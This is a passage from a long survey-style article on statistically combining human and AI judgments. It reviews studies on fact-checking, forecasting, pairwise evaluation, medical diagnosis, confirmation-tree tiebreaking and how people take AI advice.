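log-odds of the first version = β₀ + βₕ*x*ₕ + βₘ*x*ₘ

Each *x* is one party's confidence, with a minus sign if that party chose the second version. Suppose β₀ is zero and the fitted weights are 0.02 for the person and 3 for the model. The model picks the first version with a perplexity gap of 0.5, which contributes +1.5. If the person picks the second version with a confidence of 60 out of 100, that contributes −1.2, and the combined prediction is the first version, with a probability of 57%. If the person's confidence is 90, that contributes −1.8, and the combined prediction is the second version, also with a probability of 57%.

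The three models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding a person improved all seven teams that could be formed from the models alone. The regression was also more accurate than the Bayesian joint model, on average across the three person-model pairs. Yáñez and colleagues had replaced the joint model because it was slow and hard to extend, and it would have needed 12 to 13 days of computing here. The paper shows the accuracies only as graphs. It reports a significance level below 0.01 for the comparison with the joint model, but this can't be right, because with only three pairs the published test statistic corresponds to about 0.055 in a two-sided test. The seven teams also reuse the same three models and the same human answers, so their results are much weaker evidence than seven separate confirmations would be.

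Yáñez and colleagues deliberately matched the humans and models closely in ability. They used the questions written by GPT-4 because the models' lead was smaller on those than on expert-written ones, and they left out the models that scored highest on the benchmark. The result therefore extends the image findings to a task that depends on knowledge, but only for partners of similar accuracy.

### Rating what an AI has written

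Companies need to check the text that language models produce, and a model can do much of the checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested whether people still improve the result. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, was factually accurate. The ground truth came from more careful human raters.

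The AI rater searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict. The human ratings came from 475 online workers and averaged 5.5 per sentence. The combination was a form of deferral that kept the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the workers' majority vote.

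| Sentences | AI | Human majority vote | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| The 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| The other 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% | 92.4% |

The last row follows from the published figures in the other two. When the AI was unsure, its accuracy fell by 32 percentage points and the people's by only 11, so low AI confidence marked sentences on which people did better. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used for scoring, which inflates the result a little, although a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. Each human judgment was a vote of five or six people. A single rater was right only 75.1% of the time over the whole set, so one person would probably have helped less.

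In another version, the people who rated the 280 sentences could see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict. The combination then reached 91.3%.

A follow-up with much more varied questions found almost no gain. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used eight sets of questions on reading long texts, looking up facts, graduate-level science, reasoning puzzles and detecting deception by AI systems. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and three to five online workers answered it independently. On 952 test questions, the workers' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time and the model was right 68.9% of the time. The best deferral rule reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had only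 a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small.

Their data suggest two reasons for the difference from the DeepMind result. First, the people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect choice between the two answers would have reached only 77.8% accuracy. Second, the model's low confidence did not identify the questions where people were better. On 122 test questions where the model was least sure, it was right 37.7% of the time and the people 28.4%. Choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy on those questions to 53.3%, so the people knew some answers that the model didn't, but the confidence ratings gave too little indication of which ones. On the three sets about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

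That last failure matters for oversight because the deception sets were among those where people came closest to the model. On one, Hidden Agenda, people scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%. People noticed attempts at social manipulation, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. To use this difference, a rule would need some signal other than confidence, such as the type of threat.

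The participants were lay people, and specialists might have contributed much more on the science questions. Both studies tested only deferral. Neither paper reports a fusion rule, which could be fitted to the same records and use the people's votes on every question.

### When raters disagree about what is good

Unlike factual claims, which have a correct answer at least in principle, many evaluations of text have none because they ask which of two responses is better. Developers increasingly use language models for these evaluations too, and such "judges" often favour whichever response comes first.

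*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines human and model judgments of this kind with a method derived from Dawid and Skene's. Each pair of responses has a hidden distribution over three verdicts: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Each human rater has a three-by-three confusion matrix, and each model judge has one number for its position bias. The method updates all these estimates as new pairs arrive, without ground truth.

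To measure the bias, the model judges every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Position bias adds to A's score when A comes first and subtracts the same amount when A comes second, while the real preference stays the same. If *ℓ*₁ and *ℓ*₂ are the log-odds of A over B in the two orders, then

preference = (*ℓ*₁ + *ℓ*₂) / 4

bias = (*ℓ*₁ − *ℓ*₂) / 4

Suppose a judge favours A by 4 to 1 when A comes first and is evenly split when A comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so both the preference and the bias are 0.35. In this model the odds without bias are e to the power of twice the preference, so the judge would favour A by 2 to 1. Testing only one order would not show how much of the 4 to 1 came from position. Real judges usually give a verdict without probabilities, so the method has to combine evidence from many pairs.

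The main test used SummEval, a collection of news article summaries. Three experts, five crowdworkers and GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, judged 1,000 pairs, a fifth of which were held out. There was no ground truth, so the task was to predict one person's judgments from everyone else's.

| Evidence used | Accuracy in predicting experts | Accuracy in predicting crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| People and model | 65.3% | 42.3% |
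| Model only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| People only | 43.7% | 68.9% |

The combination did better than either source alone for the experts. For the crowdworkers, it did better than the model but was 26.6 percentage points worse than using the other people alone. A simpler method that used only human labels did equally well on crowdworkers, at 69.1%, and worse on experts, at 38.0%.

Fusion assumes that every source reports the same underlying answer with some error. Here the experts and the crowdworkers seem to have judged summaries by different standards, with the model's judgments closer to the experts'. Adding the model pulled the estimated answer towards the experts, and the method then treated the crowd's different standard as error. More data would not fix this. The analyst has to either decide first whose judgment the combination should predict or fit the groups separately.

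The method's verdicts still tended to be less certain on pairs where people disagreed more (rank correlation 0.40), so an organisation could use this uncertainty to decide which pairs to review again.

### Safe use of an AI whose quality is unknown

All of these rules either learn from past cases or assume something about how reliable each source is. A scientist who asks a new language model which of several untried experiments will work has no past cases to learn from. Byun and Wilder analyse what the scientist can do without risking a loss of accuracy.

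Their basic model concerns numerical forecasts. With θ for the true outcome, *H* for the person's forecast and *M* for the AI's,

θ ~ N(0, σ²)

*H* = λₕθ + εₕ

*M* = λₘθ + εₘ

The errors εₕ and εₘ are normally distributed and may be correlated. The penalty is squared error. Byun and Wilder rescale the person's forecast so that the best prediction one can make from *H* is *H* itself.

The decision-maker knows how accurate the person is and how the person's and the AI's forecasts vary together, because AI forecasts are easy to obtain. The decision-maker does not know the covariance between the AI's forecast and the outcome (their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations), and learning it would require running the experiments. A rule is safe if it is at least as good as the person alone for every value of this covariance that the decision-maker considers possible, and better for at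 least one.

If this covariance were known, the AI would help whenever its forecast contained any information about the outcome beyond the person's. Under uncertainty that isn't enough, since the decision-maker must also know in which direction to adjust. Let δ be the lowest covariance with the outcome that the decision-maker considers possible, and γ the highest possible covariance between the two parties' errors. A rule that adds a positive multiple of the AI's forecast to the person's is safe if and only if

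γ < δ × Var(*H* | θ) / Var(*H*)

The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. If the person's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the condition holds for any AI that is certain to be even slightly informative. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, in proportion to the correlation. For a nearly perfect forecaster, the fraction is close to zero, so almost any shared error rules out safe use.

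Under the paper's assumptions, the condition holds exactly when δ is greater than the known covariance between the two forecasts. In other words, it must be certain that the AI's forecasts vary more closely with the outcomes than with the person's forecasts.

In an invented example, the outcomes have a variance of 1. The person's forecasts and the AI's each have a variance of 0.5, and the covariance between them is 0.25. The person's squared error is 0.50.

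| What the decision-maker knows about the AI's covariance with the outcome | Lowest error a rule can guarantee |
|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.50 | 0.33 |
| It is at least 0.40 | 0.44 |
| It is at least 0.30 | 0.49 |
| It is at least 0.25 | 0.50, no safe gain |

In the first row, the AI is as good as the person and their errors are unrelated, so combining the forecasts removes a third of the error. A decision-maker who can only be sure of 0.30 must use such a small weight that almost all of the guaranteed gain disappears. If the AI is in fact as good as in the first row, that weight would lower the error to 0.44.

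These figures use the rule that first removes from the AI's forecast the part one could predict from the person's. The paper also gives the largest guaranteed improvement for the simpler rule that adds a multiple of the AI's forecast directly:

(δ × Var(*H* | θ) / Var(*H*) − γ)² / Var(*M*)

In the 0.40 case, this comes to 0.045 instead of 0.06. Byun and Wilder prove similar results for yes/no investment decisions and for forecasts related to the outcome by a curve instead of a straight line. For the investment decisions, the safe rule is to overrule the person only if even a pessimistic reading of the AI's forecast justifies it.

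They then measured errors in two sets of real forecasts, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. One set, from ForecastBench, contained 7,383 human forecasts of future events. The other contained human forecasts of effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments.

| | ForecastBench | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Person's squared error | 0.514 | 0.0104 |
| Model's squared error | 0.451 | 0.0285 |
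| Person's error after the best correction | 0.154 | 0.00524 |
| Error of the safe combination | 0.154 | 0.00510 |
| Correlation between the two parties' errors | 0.963 | 0.216 |

Errors were positively correlated on both, which is the difficult case. The safe combination gained nothing on ForecastBench and about 3% on the survey experiments. Byun and Wilder tried several prompts to make the model's errors more different, such as asking it to correct likely human mistakes or to reason against the obvious answer. Only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments turned a correlation negative, moving it from 0.216 to −0.338. The safe combination then had an error of 0.00490, about 6% below the person's. They conclude that models probably need training to supply information that people lack, as Wilder and others had trained image networks to do in 2020.

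The ForecastBench correlation may overstate how much evidence people and models share, because the outcome is part of each forecaster's error. Two forecasters who answer "50%" to every question make identical errors even if they have exchanged no information. The raw errors are also strangely large. With outcomes coded as 0 and 1, answering "50%" every time gives a squared error of 0.25, half of what the people and the model scored before correction. The contrarian prompt cut the model's error from 0.451 to 0.216, as one would expect if many of the original forecasts favored the wrong outcome.

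The theory also sets a demanding standard by requiring a guarantee before any outcomes are known, so failing it doesn't mean the AI has nothing to add. Byun and Wilder note that the researchers who collected the survey forecasts found independent information in both the human and the AI predictions. After enough experiments, a regression could estimate the right weights for combining them.

### A forecast that a person made worse

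Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran a forecasting tournament on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Models and people read the same summaries of about 500 words, with the projects' names removed, and predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers collected all forecasts within 72 hours, before the campaigns closed, so nobody could know the results in advance.

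Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and the projects' wins determined its ranking. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all the projects. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted order and the money raised. It is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the outcome |
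|---|---|
| Managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |

Adding the best person to the best model lowered the score, while adding a second strong model raised it slightly but not significantly. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person checking a better model reintroduces errors the model had avoided.

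The study's combinations used standard voting and averaging methods that, like the plain averages in face matching, ignore how accurate each forecaster is. Better weights would probably not have made the combination much better than the model alone. If one treats the rank correlations as ordinary correlations, an equally weighted combination that scores 0.67 implies that the investor's and the model's rankings correlated at about 0.58, the top of the range the study reports between investors and leading models. At that correlation, even ideal weights give about 0.74, the same as the model alone, because the model's ranking already contained nearly everything useful in the investor's. Had the correlation been 0.2, ideal weights would have given about 0.80.

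The design made such an overlap likely. Investors normally meet founders, call customers and know an industry, but here they had only the same summary as the model. The results are also imprecise because there were only 30 projects. The gap between the best investor and the best model, 0.45 against 0.74, had a *p*-value of 0.063, so chance could easily account for the smaller drop from 0.74 to 0.67.

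### Pooled diagnoses

The largest set of independent answers comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,133 written case descriptions and 40,762 diagnoses from physicians on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for practising on such cases. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, received the same descriptions. Each physician or model could list several possible diagnoses in order of likelihood.

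There is no fixed list of classes here, so a confusion matrix would be hopeless. The medical vocabulary used in the study has more than 83,000 disorders, and a matrix for them would have about seven billion entries. The study first matched each answer to a standard code, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer. A diagnosis then received a score of

(weight of the source) / (its position on that source's list)

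and the combined list ranked the diagnoses by their total scores. Each model had its own weight, estimated from a fifth of the cases. All physicians shared one weight, because most had answered too few cases to get their own.

Suppose a model has a weight of 1.2 and a physician a weight of 1. The model lists pneumonia first and a pulmonary embolism second, and the physician lists only the embolism. Pneumonia scores 1.2 and the embolism 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so the embolism comes first. If the model had not listed the embolism, pneumonia would have come first, by 1.2 to 1. Unlike a plain weighted vote, this rule can put either party's first choice on top, because list position serves as a rough measure of confidence.

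Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases, and the models did so in 46% to 66%, depending on the model. One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, though the paper gives the combined accuracies only as graphs. When a model missed the diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. A physician, the best model, or both listed the correct diagnosis in about 76% of cases.

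Zöller and colleagues also tested part of what the pair test covers. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, which matches the latent correlations in the image data. The very large number of possible answers also helps, because two parties who err independently will rarely name the same wrong disease. Agreement is therefore much stronger evidence of a correct diagnosis than it is of a correct answer in a yes/no task.

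The vignettes came from an editorial board that may have chosen them for their teaching value and left out routine and very rare cases. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would make fewer errors for physicians to correct.

Smaller studies of medical images report gains from even simpler rules. *CT radiomics and human-machine hybrid system for differentiating mediastinal lymphomas* (2024) added each radiologist's diagnosis as an extra vote to a statistical model's votes on which of two kinds of chest tumour a patient had. Accuracy rose from 73% to 83% for the senior radiologist, and from 68% to 82% and 56% to 79% for two junior ones. These gains are relative to the radiologists alone, and the model might have been as accurate without them.

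*Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* (2026) applied the "either one" rule to hip X-rays, reporting a fracture if either the radiologist or the AI was definite about one. The rule missed only 2 of 197 fractures (1.0%), the lowest miss rate of any approach in the study. But it also produces a false alarm whenever either the radiologist or the AI does, so the miss rate alone doesn't show that the combination is better.

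### A second person to break ties

*The hybrid confirmation tree* describes a rule for yes/no decisions that needs no weights or training data. A person and a model decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides.

Suppose people are 75% accurate, the model is 80% accurate and all errors are independent. The first person and the model agree on the right answer in 60% of cases and disagree in 35%. The second person settles three-quarters of those disagreements correctly, so the tree is right in about 86% of cases and needs an average of 1.35 people per case. A majority vote of three people would reach 84% and need an average of 2.4 people, even if the third answered only when the first two disagreed.

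The tree overrules the model only when both people disagree with it, and two such people who agree with each other are right 90% of the time. The tree therefore beats the model alone only if the model is less than 90% accurate. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the tree would be right only 92% of the time.

The study applied the rule to six existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and geopolitical forecasting. The rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But as the calculation shows, a good enough model would do better without the tree. The tree's practical attraction is that at least one person has approved every final decision.

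### Use outside research

No published account appears to describe a hospital, company or forecasting group that routinely uses either the 2021 fusion formula or the 2022 Bayesian joint model. Zöller and colleagues call their work a proof of principle, and the combined rule in the hip-fracture study was theoretical. The supernova search mentioned at the start comes closest to regular use.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* says that practical implementations of independent human–AI aggregation are "limited" because most methods need complicated weights and training data. The expense of having a person judge every case is probably another reason. When doctors work with an AI, they more often see its answer first and then make the decision themselves.

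## Experiments in which people see the AI's answer

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who answered without seeing the AI's prediction. Experiments in which people do see it measure how well they use advice, not how much information two separate answers contain.

### How advice changes the person's label

Suppose a person sorts photographs into bears and dogs and, unaided, is right 90% of the time on both. An answer of "bear" is nine times as likely for a bear as for a dog (0.90 / 0.10). Suppose instead that the person sees the AI's answer first and switches to it in a quarter of disagreements, whether or not the AI is right. When the AI's answer is "bear", the person says "bear" for 92.5% of the bears (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.25) and 32.5% of the dogs (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25), so the ratio falls from 9 to 2.8.

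A confusion matrix fitted to the unaided labels still implies a ratio of 9. If the model gives bear 0.70 and the person agrees, the fusion formula returns 95%, but the correct figure is 87%. The formula overstates the evidence from agreement because it counts the AI's opinion twice, once through the AI's own probability and once through the person's label. In this example, disagreement is as strong evidence as it was without advice, because the person now answers "dog" for 67.5% of the dogs and 7.5% of the bears, which is still 9 to 1.

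Recording the person's own answer before showing the AI's, as several of the studies below did, is simpler than fitting new matrices to the advised answers. Fitting new matrices requires a separate one for each answer the AI can show. With sixteen classes, that means 4,096 entries instead of 256, and more if the person also sees the AI's confidence. The matrices would also go out of date whenever people came to trust the AI more or less.

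### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well the two did together. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126, of which 74 met their criteria. Those 74 papers described 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the meta-analysis in October 2024, and MIT Sloan (2024) called it the first large-scale one on its subject.

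The experiments scored performance differently, so the meta-analysis converts each difference to Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). So AI help usually improved people's work, but on average there was no complementarity.

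When people chose from a fixed list of options, the average effect of combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, too few to rule out an average of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Which party was stronger mattered more. The average was +0.46 when people were better than the AI, and −0.54 when the AI was better. One research team had run the same experiment on several tasks, and two of them illustrate the contrast:

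| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But part of the contrast arises because people working with the AI are compared with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. People gained 14 points from the AI on hotel reviews and only 9 on birds, but on hotel reviews they had to beat the AI's 73% instead of their own 55%. Across the whole collection, AI help also raised people's scores more when the AI was stronger (by 0.74) than when the people were stronger (by 0.46).

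In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence about advice. It doesn't test fusion directly, so its figure of −0.23 doesn't measure how well a statistical rule would have done with the same people's unaided answers.

The same three researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI, which their first study had hardly covered. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers. The average effect of combining people and AI was +0.53 compared with people alone and −0.35 compared with the better of the two alone. The second figure is based on only the 54 experiments that had tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Its confidence interval also overlaps the first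 study's, so there is no good evidence that combinations have become worse. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

### Independent answers compared with advice

Comparing advice with an independent combination requires people's answers to the same cases with and without the AI's help. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found ten datasets of this kind, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Their independent rule was the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. They applied it to every pair of people who had answered a case without AI help, averaged its accuracy over pairs and then over cases, and compared this with the average accuracy of people who had seen the AI's answer.

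| Task | AI's accuracy | Gain of the tree over advice, in points | People needed per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.6 | 1.49 |
| Predicting rearrest | 67% | 5.8 | 1.38 |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 83% | 4.7 | 1.35 |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 1.42 |
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | 80% | 3.3 | 1.33 |
| True and false headlines | 52% | 3.0 | 1.48 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 | 1.20 |
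| Tone of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 | 1.22 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| Tone of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 | 1.30 |

The tree was ahead on all ten, by 4.45 points in the pooled estimate. On four of them (the smaller skin cancer study, headlines, non-expert colonoscopy and beer reviews) the 95% interval includes zero.

The tree's gain over advice came from cases where the AI was right and the person was wrong. When people disagreed with a correct AI, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the tree's second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, was right 71% of the time. Advice worked better when the AI was wrong. People then kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person was right only 47% of the time. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%. The tree therefore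 gains about 0.21 × 0.37, or 7.8 percentage points, and loses about 0.13 × 0.33, or 4.3 points. The net gain of 3.5 points is a little below the pooled estimate, which comes from a separate statistical model.

The drop from 71% to 47% also indicates that people tend to err on the same cases as the AI, even when nobody has seen anyone else's answer. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the second person would do about equally well in both situations.

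Berger and colleagues describe advice-taking with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between a poor ability to tell good advice from bad and a general reluctance to take advice. People in these datasets had both weaknesses. Based on the pooled rates above, their ability to tell right advice from wrong was about 0.43 on the standard scale, where 0 means no ability and 1 is still modest. The theory correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

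The comparison somewhat favors the tree over advice, because the tree used a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. Part of its gain may come from that extra opinion rather than from independence. The study didn't include a fairer comparison, in which a second advised person would settle the doubtful cases.

Four of the datasets also had conditions with AI explanations, 16 in all. The tree did better in 11, about equally well in 2 and worse in 3. But in three of the 11, people saw only an explanation, such as highlighted words, without the AI's answer. In the other eight, the tree's advantage was usually small and only one had a 95% interval that excluded zero, so the count of 11 overstates the tree's advantage over people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation.

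All three defeats were on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. The largest defeat, by 6 points, came when people saw the AI's answer and a statement of how accurate the AI was. People who are nearly guessing make poor tiebreakers, and telling them that the AI is much more accurate may be enough to make them follow it.

The tiebreaker's ability also matters. The tree beat advice for first readers of every skill level when the tiebreaker was of middling ability, but it did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when the tiebreaker was weak. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest having junior staff read first and senior staff settle the disagreements.

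### What the tree can't do

The tree has a simple accuracy formula if all errors are independent. With *p* for the accuracy of each person and *q* for the AI's,

*A*(tree) = *p*² + 2*pq*(1 − *p*)

For the hotel reviews, *p* is 0.51 and *q* is 0.87, which gives 69%. Always following the AI would give 87%. So even where the tree beat plain advice by the widest margin, both did much worse than the AI alone.

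In all six datasets of the earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the machine alone beat the tree, but the tree beat majority votes of up to 15 people. The tree can beat both the machine and a majority vote of three people only if the machine is more accurate than one person, but not by much. In the earlier example, where people were 75% accurate, the machine's accuracy has to be between 75% and 90%. This range narrows or disappears when people's errors resemble the machine's.

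The tree gives its users some control over the kind of error it makes, because they can move the threshold at which the AI reports, say, a tumour. If the AI reports a tumour in every scan, the tree reports one whenever either person does. If the AI never reports a tumour, the tree reports one only when both people do. Thresholds in between let users trade missed tumours against false alarms, which they can't do with a vote among three people.

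### When people count shared evidence twice

When people double count evidence that they share with an adviser, economists call it correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues give a Bayesian account of how much damage it does. For squared error and some related measures, they prove that

(improvement from advice) = (value of the AI's new information) − (cost of using it badly)

The first term is what an ideal user would gain. If the second term is larger, seeing the advice makes the person less accurate, even though the advice contains information the person doesn't have.

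Their main model concerns estimates of a number. The person and the AI each average a set of equally reliable clues, and some clues appear in both sets. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person with correlation neglect weights both averages by the number of clues behind them, as if no clue appeared twice:

estimate = (τ₀μ₀ + τₕ*H* + τₐ*A*) / (τ₀ + τₕ + τₐ)

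Here *H* and *A* are the two averages, τₕ and τₐ are the numbers of clues, and μ₀ is what the person expected beforehand, which counts as τ₀ clues.

In an invented example, the person has 20 clues, including 80% of the AI's clues. The prior expectation counts as much as 4 clues, and each clue has an error variance of 1. The table shows the average squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

| AI's clues (already known to the person) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with advice | Ideal use of both |
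|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (8) | 41.7 | 71.4 | 43.3 | 38.5 |
| 20 (16) | 41.7 | 41.7 | 39.3 | 35.7 |
| 25 (20) | 41.7 | 34.5 | 37.1 | 34.5 |

The weakest AI's answer adds two new clues, but the person also double-counts eight clues they already had and ends up worse off. With the middle AI, the new clues help more than the double counting hurts, which produces complementarity. The strongest AI has every clue the person has, so the person can only make its estimate worse.

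Working through the formula, advice makes this person worse exactly when

τₐ < (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τₕ)

In the example, the limit is 14.4 clues. If the person has half of the AI's clues or fewer, the right-hand side is zero or negative and advice never hurts. When overlap is very high (above about 92% in this example), advice is never the best arrangement, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

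Independent evidence from two sources, by contrast, can justify much more confidence than either source alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms for 1% of healthy people. An alarm from either one, considered alone, makes the disease only 6.5% likely, which may be too low to justify treatment, but two independent alarms make it 83% likely.

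The model assumes that people know how accurate the AI is and give its advice full weight, but the people in the ten datasets rejected correct advice two times out of three. People who discount advice this way double count less but also lose more of the new information in it. The model is best read as showing what can go wrong for people who trust an AI as much as its accuracy deserves.

It also predicts that a steadily improving AI will eventually do better alone unless people learn to use it better. A fixed rule for combining the answers is easier to correct than the way people use the AI, because an organisation can refit the rule if it has records of the human and AI answers.

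### Confidence that separates right from wrong

The AI's confidence could help people if they can't tell good advice from bad. Li and Steyvers (2025, *Beyond Accuracy*) tested this with 110 people. Participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and named the most common of four colours. On each of 100 trials, they gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds. They learned the correct answer after every trial.

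Each person worked with one of five AIs. Four were 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure of this separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.50, confidence is no better than chance at separating them, and at 1 it separates them perfectly.

| AI's accuracy | How well its confidence separates right from wrong | People before advice | People after advice |
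|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

People were about as accurate as the AI when its confidence scores were useless, and 12 points more accurate than it when the scores were nearly perfect. The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the people it helped were on their own, but they did as well with it as with the best of the other AIs.

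People used the best confidence scores well. Those who saw the AI with these scores reached 78% accuracy. Someone who followed that AI whenever it was right, and otherwise relied on their own judgment with its 53% accuracy, would reach 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.53, or 84%, if the AI's mistakes fell on pictures of ordinary difficulty. As with fusion, two equally accurate models can differ greatly in how much they add to a person's answer, depending on their confidence scores.

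This seems to conflict with the 2024 meta-analysis, in which showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Both results could hold if the AIs' confidence scores in those earlier experiments were poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The dot task was also unusually favourable because people got feedback after every trial and so learned what the scores meant. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a reading was correct, or never find out.

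### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and then made a final decision. Their condition for complementarity concerns the cases where the two diagnoses differ. In these cases, the final decision must be right more than half the time both when clinicians keep their own diagnosis ("Human Correction") and when they switch to the AI's ("Algorithmic Correction"). If the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, only Human Correction needs checking, because it then implies Algorithmic Correction.

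| Study | Clinicians first | AI | Final decision | Kept own answer: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflamed tissue | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |
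| Endoscopy, colorectal growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |

The final decision was more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in the last three studies, the only three in which the clinicians started out more accurate than the AI. The same pattern appears in the 2024 meta-analysis. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven studies, so the final decision did not beat both in the other four because clinicians kept their own answer when they should have switched.

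Campagner and colleagues call these failures a "dominance trap". They argue that a strong AI can keep people from correcting it, because people who rely heavily on it stop looking for its mistakes. That may well happen in long-term use, but in the four failed studies, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI, which points to a problem other than heavy reliance.

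The radiologists lacked a way to choose when to keep their original answer. On the knee scans, the radiologist was right in 44% of all disagreements with the AI and in 46% of those where the radiologist kept the original answer, so choosing at random would have worked almost as well. On the colorectal growths, the figures were 58% and 79%, so the endoscopists were good at recognising which of the AI's answers to reject. This is harder with a stronger AI because it is wrong in fewer of the disagreements.

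The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, and the X-ray study, which had the largest gain, used only 12 images. The two colonoscopy rows in the comparison of advice with the tree come from the colorectal study. Advice worked well in that study, but the tree was still 1 to 2 points more accurate, although it needed a second endoscopist in 20% to 25% of cases.

People in these studies sometimes changed their answer even though the AI had agreed with it, which a rule for combining two yes/no answers normally can't do. In 245 of the 10,580 colorectal decisions, the endoscopist's first answer and the AI's were both wrong, but the endoscopist's final answer was right. In another 173, both were right and the final answer was wrong. The endoscopists saw the videos again at least two weeks later, so a fresh look may explain these changes better than the AI's advice does.

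### Choosing between fusion and advice

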